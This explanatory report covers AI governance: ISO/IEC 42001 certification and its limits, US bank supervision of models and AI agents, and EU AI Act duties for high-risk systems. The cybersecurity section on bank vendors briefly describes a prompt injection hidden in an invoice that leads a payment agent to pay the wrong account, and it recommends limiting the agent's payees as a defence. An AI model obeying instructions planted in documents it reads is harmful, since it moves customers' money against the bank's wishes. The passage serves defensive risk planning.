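| AI objectives | "Reduce the gap to two points by June", with a method of measuring it | "Be a leader in ethical AI" |
| Competence records | Show that the person who tests for bias has done such tests under supervision | Show that all staff watched a 20-minute video |
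| Data records | Give the source of each set of essays, the schools' consent and the known gaps | "Customer data, 2019–2024" |
| Life-cycle records | Requirements, test report, approval and rollback plan for release 5.2 | A test report with a later date than the release |
| Monitoring results and event logs | Compare suggested marks with teachers' final marks every month | A chart showing that the service was online |
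| Internal audit report | An auditor from another team sampled three releases and found one without approval | The head of data science audited the data science team and found nothing |
| Management review | Minutes record a decision to delay a launch | Slides from the meeting, with no decisions |
| Corrective action record | Gives the cause of the missing approval, the change to the release software and a check three months later | "Reminded staff to get approval" |

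An internal audit that found a problem is better evidence than one that found nothing, provided the company dealt with the problem. An experienced auditor will wonder whether an audit with no findings was thorough, though first-time applicants often want one.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation that runs the AI, not for the auditor. Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for management systems, and, since July 2025, one specific to AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, covers topics including conflicts of interest, competence, audit time and the content of certificates.

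ISO/IEC's final draft of the same standard (2025) details the rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI or information security, on data protection, or on risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses that contain only generic information. The marking company therefore can't hire the same firm to write its AI policy and certify its AI management system.

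The draft also requires the certification body to match its auditors' knowledge to the client's AI and line of business, which for the marking company means language models and education. Because one person may not know all of this, the draft allows a team to cover the necessary skills between them. This rule probably improves audit quality more than any other, because an auditor who knows only security could accept a test report that compares the model with itself.

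A compulsory annex in the draft bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments, so a certification body can't offer a cheap one-day audit to a company with 300 AI developers.

Accreditation bodies check certification bodies. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* names Schellman as the company's certifier, and Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so a customer should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm it in that body's directory.

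Several well-known certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 set rules on AI competence and audit time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, followed in January 2025. Both certificates are accredited.

### Two published scopes

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) gives the full scope of certification for Automation Anywhere, a California company whose software automates office work. The certificate is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 and cites version 1.2 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 4 June 2025. It covers all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including its AI agents, its own models and language models from other suppliers. The software runs on cloud servers that Automation Anywhere manages.

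This is a broad scope, but it has limits:

- A customer who runs the software on their own servers should ask whether the certificate applies, because the scope describes hosting on servers the company manages.
- The scope covers products for customers, so AI that the company's own staff use for other purposes appears to be outside it.
- The only location is the headquarters in San Jose. Customer support and several other departments there are "restricted inclusions", a term the certificate does not explain.
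- Language models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon are in scope as components. A-LIGN could audit how Automation Anywhere chose and tested them, but not how their makers trained them.

The roles listed on the certificate are also odd. They are AI provider and AI user, although the scope includes "custom homegrown models" and the teams that design and develop the products. ISOQAR defines a company that designs and develops AI as an AI producer. There may be a good explanation, and a customer can look for it by asking which life-cycle controls the Statement of Applicability includes.

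AWS published a much narrower scope. It said its November 2024 certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock (access to AI models), Amazon Q Business (a workplace assistant), Amazon Textract (text extraction from documents) and Amazon Transcribe (speech to text). A surveillance audit in November 2025 produced no findings.

The list did not include Amazon Rekognition, which can compare faces, or SageMaker, which customers use to build their own models. A police force that used Rekognition could not rely on the certificate, even though it was buying from a certified company. By contrast, AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* lists many services under ISO/IEC 27001 and several other standards. AWS can add services to its AI certificate, so customers should check the current version instead of the announcement.

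AWS's scope also leaves out whatever customers build on its services. If the marking company runs its model on Bedrock, AWS's certificate may serve as evidence about the supplier. But customers remain responsible for their own scope, controls and conformity, as AWS states in its guide to the standard, so the marking company still has to test its own marks.

Some certification announcements omit the certificate's scope. Anthropic's describes policies, testing and oversight, then refers readers to the certificate in its Trust Center. Anthropic's support article on its commercial products lists the certificate and sends users of Claude's consumer versions to a different page. A school whose teachers use personal accounts would need to check the certificate to know whether it covers those accounts.

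### A certified process and a safe system

Critics of management system certificates object that an organisation can have excellent procedures and a bad product. The certification industry accepts this limit in its ISO/IEC 42001 documents. A-LIGN states on Automation Anywhere's certificate that the certificate does not imply certification of any product, process or service, inside or outside the scope. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to have insurance or similar cover, with a note that this is not product liability.

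The marking company could therefore be certified with a four-point gap between groups in its marks, provided it had found the gap, assessed the harm, chosen a treatment and followed its own plan. The standard sets no maximum gap and no minimum accuracy, so an auditor who thinks four points is unfair to pupils has no clause to cite unless the company has broken a law or its own limit.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for human oversight and has followed them in the cases sampled, but this does not make a neural network's decisions explainable. BSI's marketing material therefore goes too far in claiming that the standard demonstrates that an organisation's AI systems have human oversight and that people can trace and explain the systems' decisions.

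Defenders reply that the process is worth certifying because the product keeps changing. A laboratory could test release 5.2 of the marking model thoroughly, but the results might be of little use for judging release 5.3 a month later. Under a working management system, the company has to test both. Security teams already accept this reasoning, since an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has never meant that a company's software has no vulnerabilities. Companies that want to label a product as certified can use a separate product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO/IEC notes that such a scheme can use the management system certificate to avoid testing the same things twice.

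The reply is a good reason to have the certificate, but it doesn't answer the objection for a buyer. A school needs the test results to judge whether the marks are fair. The certificate makes it more likely that these results exist and that somebody acted on them. A sensible buyer would ask for the scope, the Statement of Applicability and the latest comparison between groups of pupils, and would be suspicious of a certified supplier that could not produce the comparison.

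Regulators may also want more than ISO/IEC 42001. Europe has adopted the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition, but following the standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which extends its older Cloud Controls Matrix to AI, is another option for companies whose customers already rely on cloud security audits. *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and version 1.1 raised the number to 247 in June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The matrix is free and includes mappings to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI RMF.

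Companies can show that they follow it through an assurance scheme called STAR for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers in a public registry. It can also have software validate the answers to earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, but no outside auditor is involved. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which the company can attach to an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

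The marking company could therefore extend its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to AI security without getting ISO/IEC 42001. This would suit it if its customers mainly worry about someone stealing pupils' essays or tampering with the model. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a management system exists, while the matrix shows that a company has put additional AI and cloud security controls in place and had them assessed. That understates ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors also test controls in practice, but the matrix does have more than six times as many items to assess.

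ISO/IEC 42001 is the better starting point for a school worried about unfair marks because it requires impact assessment. A company that needs both can combine them at level 2. Buyers should check which level a supplier has reached and read the documents behind its STAR registry entry. The registry also lists ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and a general description of the standard, but no scope.

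## What US bank examiners look for

Government examination is mandatory for US banks, unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which is voluntary. Examiners come back regularly and can ask to see almost any record. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state regulator and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners who find a serious weakness can require the bank to correct it, and the agency can follow up with a public order or a fine.

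AI now comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites Reuters. Examiners ask how banks use it in areas such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. As of the summer, they were mainly gathering facts and had not required specific practices. Banks were better prepared for these questions than most companies because they have spent years testing and documenting their statistical models, a discipline called model risk management.

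### Model risk management and SR 11-7

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a trading portfolio, partly because of an error in a new model for estimating how much the portfolio could lose. A spreadsheet formula in the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This halved the result, which made the markets look calmer than they were and the trades look safer.

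The Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued guidance on such problems on 4 April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and it shaped the practice for the next 15 years. Its central requirement was validation, in which people who did not build a model check whether it works. Validation has three parts, which are easiest to see in a model that predicts which small businesses will fail to repay their loans:

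- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator asks whether the design makes sense. If all the training data come from years of economic growth, the model has never seen a recession.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with events. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 340 occurred, the bank has to find out why and may need to rebuild the model.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank watches for changes in its customers, products or markets that could make the model less accurate.

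### SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, also replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC issued the same guidance to its banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the validator's three tasks but is looser than SR 11-7 in many other respects.

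| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods of this kind; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most rule-based software are out |
| Which banks | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
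| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank does not comply | Examiners could criticise it | No criticism for non-compliance alone |

As an exception to the last row, the agencies can still act against a bank if poor model management leads it to break the law or operate unsafely. An examiner could therefore criticise a bank if an unchecked model had led it to make thousands of bad loans, but not merely for skipping a validation report.

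How much work a bank should put into managing a model's risk depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that prices $9 billion of mortgages needs thorough validation. If a model forecasts how many customers will visit a branch, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for anyone starting to use it for something more important.

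The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because both are new and changing quickly. They expect banks to determine the controls for these systems through their ordinary governance. Other machine learning stays in scope, so the guidance applies to the loan default model but not to a language model that summarises an applicant's accounts for a loan officer. This boundary is harder to apply when the language model also extracts figures from those accounts and feeds them into the loan default model. Validators would still have good reason to test the extraction, since the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk under the guidance.

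### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC wrote its 2026 framework mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It issued the framework on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, signed by its chief national bank examiner. The framework is finished and examiners can use it now, although the OCC plans to update it regularly. It creates no requirements for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. AI helped draft the framework, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

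The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An AI agent sending money to the wrong account is an operational risk, and a chatbot misstating the terms of a loan is a compliance risk. A bank can therefore record both in its existing risk register. The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
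|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human involvement, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance, human involvement, performance monitoring, reporting |
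| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendors, internal audit |

Under data governance, the bank may consider the data the system creates as well as the data it receives. Prompts, outputs and logs can contain customers' details, and a security team that protects the customer database may have overlooked the chat logs.

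### Risk tiers for a writing assistant and a payment agent

The OCC's approach to sorting AI systems into risk tiers starts with the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters much less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

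Suppose a bank with $45 billion in assets buys one language model and uses it in two ways. The first is a writing assistant for internal memos. The second is an agent that reads invoices from business customers and pays their suppliers up to $25,000 at a time without human approval. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists nine factors that a bank could consider when classifying each use.

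| Factor | Writing assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | A clumsy or inaccurate memo | Money in the wrong account |
| Reversibility | The employee deletes the draft | An instant payment is final, so the bank has to ask for the money back |
| Customer and financial impact | Very little | Up to $25,000 a payment, many times an hour |
| Autonomy | An employee reads every draft | Pays without approval below the limit |
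| Data sensitivity | Internal text, with customer files blocked | Account numbers, balances and invoices |
| Explainability | The employee can judge the text directly | The bank must be able to tell a customer why it paid |
| Provenance | An outside supplier's model | The same model |
| Scope of permissions | Reads what the employee pastes in | Reads accounts and uses the payment system |
| Interdependencies | None that matter | Relies on fraud checks, sanctions screening and the payment network |

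The OCC calls both its tiering method and its tier definitions illustrative, so the bank can keep its own scale of low, medium and high. The assistant would be low and the agent high, even though both use the same model.

The bank may need to reclassify a system after a material change. For example, if staff started using the writing assistant for letters to rejected loan applicants, the assistant would no longer be low risk. US law entitles those applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, so even a well-written letter could break the law if it gave the wrong reason.

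### The records for each

Morrison Foerster's summary often uses "may" and "could", which fits the framework's status. So while an examiner might reasonably ask for the records below, the bank has no duty to produce this exact set.

| Record | Writing assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A paragraph: internal drafts only, no customer letters | What the agent may and may not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and what triggers human review or suspension |
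| Inventory entry | Owner, supplier and tier | Also its permissions, links to other systems, monitoring and backup arrangements |
| Tier decision | Two sentences of reasons | An assessment of each factor, with the approver's name |
| Tests | Notes from a short staff trial | Results for duplicate invoices, altered account numbers and hidden instructions, checked by people who did not build the agent |
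| Human oversight | A rule that staff read drafts before using them | Approvals above $25,000, names of the people on watch, and a drill in which they stopped the agent |
| Monitoring | Usage figures and complaints | A log of every payment, error rates, and a separate report on rare but expensive mistakes |
| Failure plan | Staff write their own memos | A tested off switch, a manual payment procedure and a way to repay customers |

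The row on human oversight covers two arrangements that the OCC distinguishes. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an action before it happens, as with payments above $25,000. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. That practical ability is missing if the agent makes 900 payments an hour, because the employee watching has four seconds for each, which is too little to read an invoice. The bank would need automatic limits, such as a pause after three payments to a new account, and the drill should show that they work.

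Good documentation lets somebody new reconstruct what happened. SR 11-7 already called for model documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operated and what its limits were. An examiner could pick one of the agent's payments from last March and ask which invoice it came from, which version of the model handled it, what checks ran and who could have stopped it. The bank can't answer these questions from a log that shows only the amount and the time.

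### Vendors and cybersecurity

The OCC treats vendors as part of assurance, alongside testing and internal audit. A bank that buys its model has to get part of its evidence from the vendor, which may refuse to share code or training data. SR 26-2 addresses the same problem for traditional models. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to learn about a vendor model's design, development data and performance, validate the model, and keep comparing its output with real results.

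SR 26-2 doesn't apply to the payment agent, but the OCC considers some of its principles useful for generative AI if the bank adapts them to models that change often and can give different answers to the same question. The bank could keep 500 old invoices with known correct payments and run each one through the agent several times every week. This would reveal a change in the model even if the supplier hadn't announced it. The contract should still require notice of changes, because the agent could make bad payments for six days between weekly tests.

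The OCC's cybersecurity components cover familiar matters such as access, secure development, monitoring, incident response and recovery. A bank may also usefully treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in. For example, an attacker could use a prompt injection in an invoice to make the payment agent pay a different account. The bank can't be sure that the model will ignore the instruction, but it can limit the damage by letting the agent pay only suppliers that the customer has already approved, and by giving someone other than the agent the right to add new ones.

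Under operational resilience, the OCC includes outside AI agents that deal with the bank through its usual channels, such as a customer's assistant logging in to pay bills. These agents won't appear in an inventory of the bank's AI, so the security team would have to look for them in login and payment traffic.

### Three lines and the security team

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit, which owns the system, benefits from it and answers for its risks. The second is the risk function, which challenges what the business unit does. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board's audit committee.

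Suppose the payments unit wants to raise the agent's limit from $25,000 to $100,000. The unit writes the case and runs the tests. A validator in the risk function tries to find fault with both, perhaps by asking why none of the test invoices was above $40,000, and can block the change. Six months later, an internal auditor samples such changes and checks whether the validator reviewed each one before it took effect. The Federal Reserve likewise says that internal auditors generally shouldn't repeat the bank's validation, but should judge whether it is rigorous.

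Bank regulators call the second line's work "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve says it depends on the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. JPMorgan's inquiry into its 2012 losses shows why standing matters. It found that the trading unit had pressed for quick approval of its new model, and that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result.

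Security work can span the first and second lines of defence. The people who create the agent's account, set its permissions and watch for attacks do first-line work, because they run controls. Many large banks have a second security group, under the chief risk officer, that sets standards and questions the first group's work. Problems arise when one team does both, because an engineer who gave the agent access to every customer account is a poor choice to judge whether it needs that access.

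A smaller bank may not have enough specialists for two groups. SR 26-2 allows some flexibility, since the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the organisation chart. The bank could have a security engineer from another department review the permissions, or pay an outside firm, as long as the reviewer can object and be taken seriously. The bank should record the reviewer's objections and what it did about each.

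### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

Banks can assess themselves with a separate framework, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which came out on 19 February 2026. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* credits it to the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that also maintains a version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for banks. People often attribute the FS AI RMF to the Treasury, which announced it together with a lexicon of AI terms. More than 100 financial institutions took part in developing the FS AI RMF, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

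The FS AI RMF turns NIST's AI RMF into 230 control objectives. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a bank first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The objectives are sorted by stage of adoption, so a bank with only a writing assistant can start with fewer than one with payment agents. Lowenstein Sandler adds that many controls come with assigned owners and the evidence an auditor would expect, neither of which the AI RMF provides.

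The framework is not binding, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners, auditors and customers' lawyers will refer to it. That seems likely, if only because the framework's 230 items are convenient for writing questionnaires.

### The burden on banks

Bankers complained for years that model risk management produced too much paperwork, and language models strengthened the complaint because a validator can't read billions of parameters the way they can read the formula in a loan default model. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing careful adoption, and reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

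Supervisors have mostly accepted the complaint. When it released the new guidance, the OCC (2026) said it was tailoring supervision to "reduce unnecessary burden". In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter treatment of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). The OCC and FDIC went further in August with standards for all examinations. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, these direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. The standards also limit "lookbacks" (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

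The American Banker article objects that the agencies removed the old expectations for generative AI in April without replacing them, while examiners would keep asking questions. It also points out that SR 11-7 was called guidance but functioned as a rule in practice, so banks have reason to doubt that SR 26-2 is only guidance. The OCC's November framework partly answers the first objection for national banks. Orrick (2026) reported in May that the three agencies also planned to request information from banks about their use of generative and agentic AI, and the replies may shape later expectations.

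The umbrella group for state bank examiners published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many small banks below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 will still face detailed questions about AI.

Others think the federal agencies have eased off too much. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Regulators are also worried. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who described growing efforts to contain AI risks.

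The lighter approach makes sense for the writing assistant because a missing form harms nobody. It is harder to defend for the payment agent, because the bank would rely on the agent's records to find a fault before it became expensive. A focus on material financial risk could also miss harm that costs the bank little, such as a two-day delay in payments to suppliers with foreign names while the agent checked them again.

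## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act is a law, whereas US banks can treat much of what their supervisors publish about AI as advice. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators have adopted. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use their systems' output.

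The EU AI Act's longest set of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. It bans a few uses. Employers, for example, may not use AI to read their staff's emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell a system intended to make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent. Some systems are subject to transparency rules, so a chatbot's developer must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Other systems, such as spam filters, face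 almost no requirements. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a separate chapter.

Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. One kind of high-risk system is AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, where the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would normally qualify. Under the Omnibus, software that only adds speed or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that sends empty lifts to the busiest floor should therefore not qualify.

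A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that marks pupils' essays is included because it evaluates learning outcomes. The only types of insurance the annex covers are life and health, so a car insurer's pricing model is excluded, even though it could overcharge a whole neighbourhood.

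A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task such as sorting applications by language. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

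### Provider and deployer

Suppose a company in Ghent sells software that scores applicants for personal loans, and a bank in Porto installs it on its own servers. The software is high-risk because credit scoring is an Annex III use. Under the definitions in the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Ghent company is the *provider* because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. If the bank had built the software for itself, it would be both.

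Most of the work falls on the provider, so a deployer needs to know what could turn it into one. Article 25 gives three ways:

- **The bank puts its own name on the software.** It could do this by offering the score to smaller banks as "Porto Score". A contract can divide the work differently between the companies.
- **It makes a substantial modification.** This means a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the bank retrains the model on its own customers, the answer depends on whether the Ghent company had planned for retraining and assessed it.
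- **It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.** If the bank set up a general writing assistant to judge who can afford a loan, it would probably become the provider of a credit-scoring system.

A security team could easily miss the last of these, because the inventory already lists the assistant as an approved, harmless tool. The inventory therefore needs a field for the approved purpose, and somebody has to check whether staff keep to it.

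When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role but must still help. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general-purpose tools will presumably put this prohibition in their terms, so a bank should check for it before building on such a tool.

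### What the provider has to keep

Six of the provider's duties resemble parts of a security or risk programme. In the table, "authority" means the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products once they are on sale. "Assessor" means an outside assessment body, if the system needs one.

| Duty | What must exist on paper | Who may ask for it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
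| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks found, measures taken, remaining risks and test results | Authority, assessor | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Data governance (10) | Origin, selection, labelling and gaps of each dataset; checks for bias | Authority, assessor; both may also need the data | Ten years for the description; no fixed period for the data |
| Technical documentation (11) | A file with everything on the list in Annex IV | Authority, assessor | Ten years |
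| Logging (12) | Automatic records of events | Authority; the deployer uses them for monitoring | At least six months |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use; security measures and tests in the technical documentation | Deployer for the instructions; authority and assessor for all of it | Ten years |
| Quality management (17) | Written policies, procedures and instructions | Authority, assessor | Ten years |

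The ten years for keeping documentation run from the day the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. For systems that banks supply or use in their financial services, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office is the authority for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Bodies that enforce equality law and other fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authority. The authority can also demand the source code as a last resort.

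### Risk management and data

The European Commission's *Article 9* describes a risk management cycle that continues throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, then estimates them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It adds what it learns after the system goes on sale and takes measures to address the risks.

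The Ghent company might find that people who have recently moved to Portugal get low scores because they have short credit histories there. It should first try to fix this in the system's design, for example by using rent payments as evidence. If that isn't enough, it adds a control, such as sending applications with short histories to a loan officer. A branch manager might also treat the score as the decision, which is a foreseeable misuse. The company has to tell the bank about any risk that remains and, where appropriate, train the bank's staff.

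The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. For example, a threshold could require 95% confidence that the share of reliable payers the model marks as unreliable differs by no more than two percentage points between newcomers and everyone else. The provider chooses the two-point limit itself, because the Act contains no such figures. Article 9 also doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so in practice the provider decides first and the authority may disagree later.

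Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a model. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to record where the data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what it assumed, and what is missing. If nearly all of the provider's past loans went to people born in Portugal, for example, it should record this and explain what it did about it.

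A company that wants to test whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic group needs to know which people belong to it, and EU data protection law mostly forbids collecting that information. The Omnibus moved the exception for bias testing to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Security teams will be familiar with conditions such as strict access controls, pseudonymisation, and deletion of the data once the company has corrected the bias. The company also has to record why other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, which could make it difficult to use an outside testing laboratory. The exception already applies, so companies can run these tests before the high-risk duties begin.

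### Technical documentation and logs

The technical documentation must exist before the system goes on the market, and the provider has to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists its contents under nine headings:

1. A general description, including the purpose, versions and instructions for use
2. The design, data, tests and security measures
3. How the system works in use, its limits, and how people oversee it
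4. Why the performance metrics suit the system
5. The risk management system
6. Changes over the system's life
7. The standards the provider applied, or what it did instead
8. The declaration of conformity
9. The plan for monitoring the system after sale

The second heading is by far the longest. It includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so a company cannot easily put its test records together after a complaint. The task is similar to writing a system security plan for a US agency, though Annex IV also covers design choices and the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Under the Omnibus, smaller companies such as the one in Ghent may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce, and outside assessors must accept it.

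Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks, follow the system's performance and notice substantial modifications. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the Ghent company has to choose its own. It would be sensible to log the time, model version, inputs, score and any decision by a loan officer to overrule the score. The bank's existing security logs probably record who opened an application but not which version of the model scored it.

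The law firm Taylor Wessing gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs, which is short for a loan. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the bank may have deleted the record of that applicant's score, and the technical documentation will only show how the model was supposed to work. The bank should base the period on how long customers have to complain, as far as data protection law allows.

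### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the general rule in Article 8 that providers should take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, so what counts as appropriate will change over time.

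*Accuracy* is how often the system is right. The provider has to declare its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so the bank can compare them with its own results. *Robustness* means coping with errors and faults and, for systems that continue to learn, limiting feedback loops. The scoring software would create such a loop if it learned only from loans the bank had granted, because it would have no data on whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

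The Act's cybersecurity requirements overlap most with existing security programmes. They cover data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to fool a model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Most of these also appear in NIST's list of attacks on machine learning, so a company could start with that list and the SP 800-53 controls NIST is matching to it. Following them would not give the company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

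### Quality management

Article 17 brings the other duties together in a written quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 things the system has to cover. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will already have versions of several: record-keeping, management of resources and suppliers, assigned responsibilities, a procedure for changes and a way to handle incidents. The Act has separate rules and deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The company will probably have less on design verification, data management from collection to deletion, and a strategy for complying with the Act.

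The effort a provider puts into meeting Article 17 should be in proportion to its size, but a small company cannot offer less protection. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to the article with a self-assessment questionnaire, which a small provider could use to find its gaps. Europe's standards bodies have written a standard for the article, EN 18286.

### Conformity assessment

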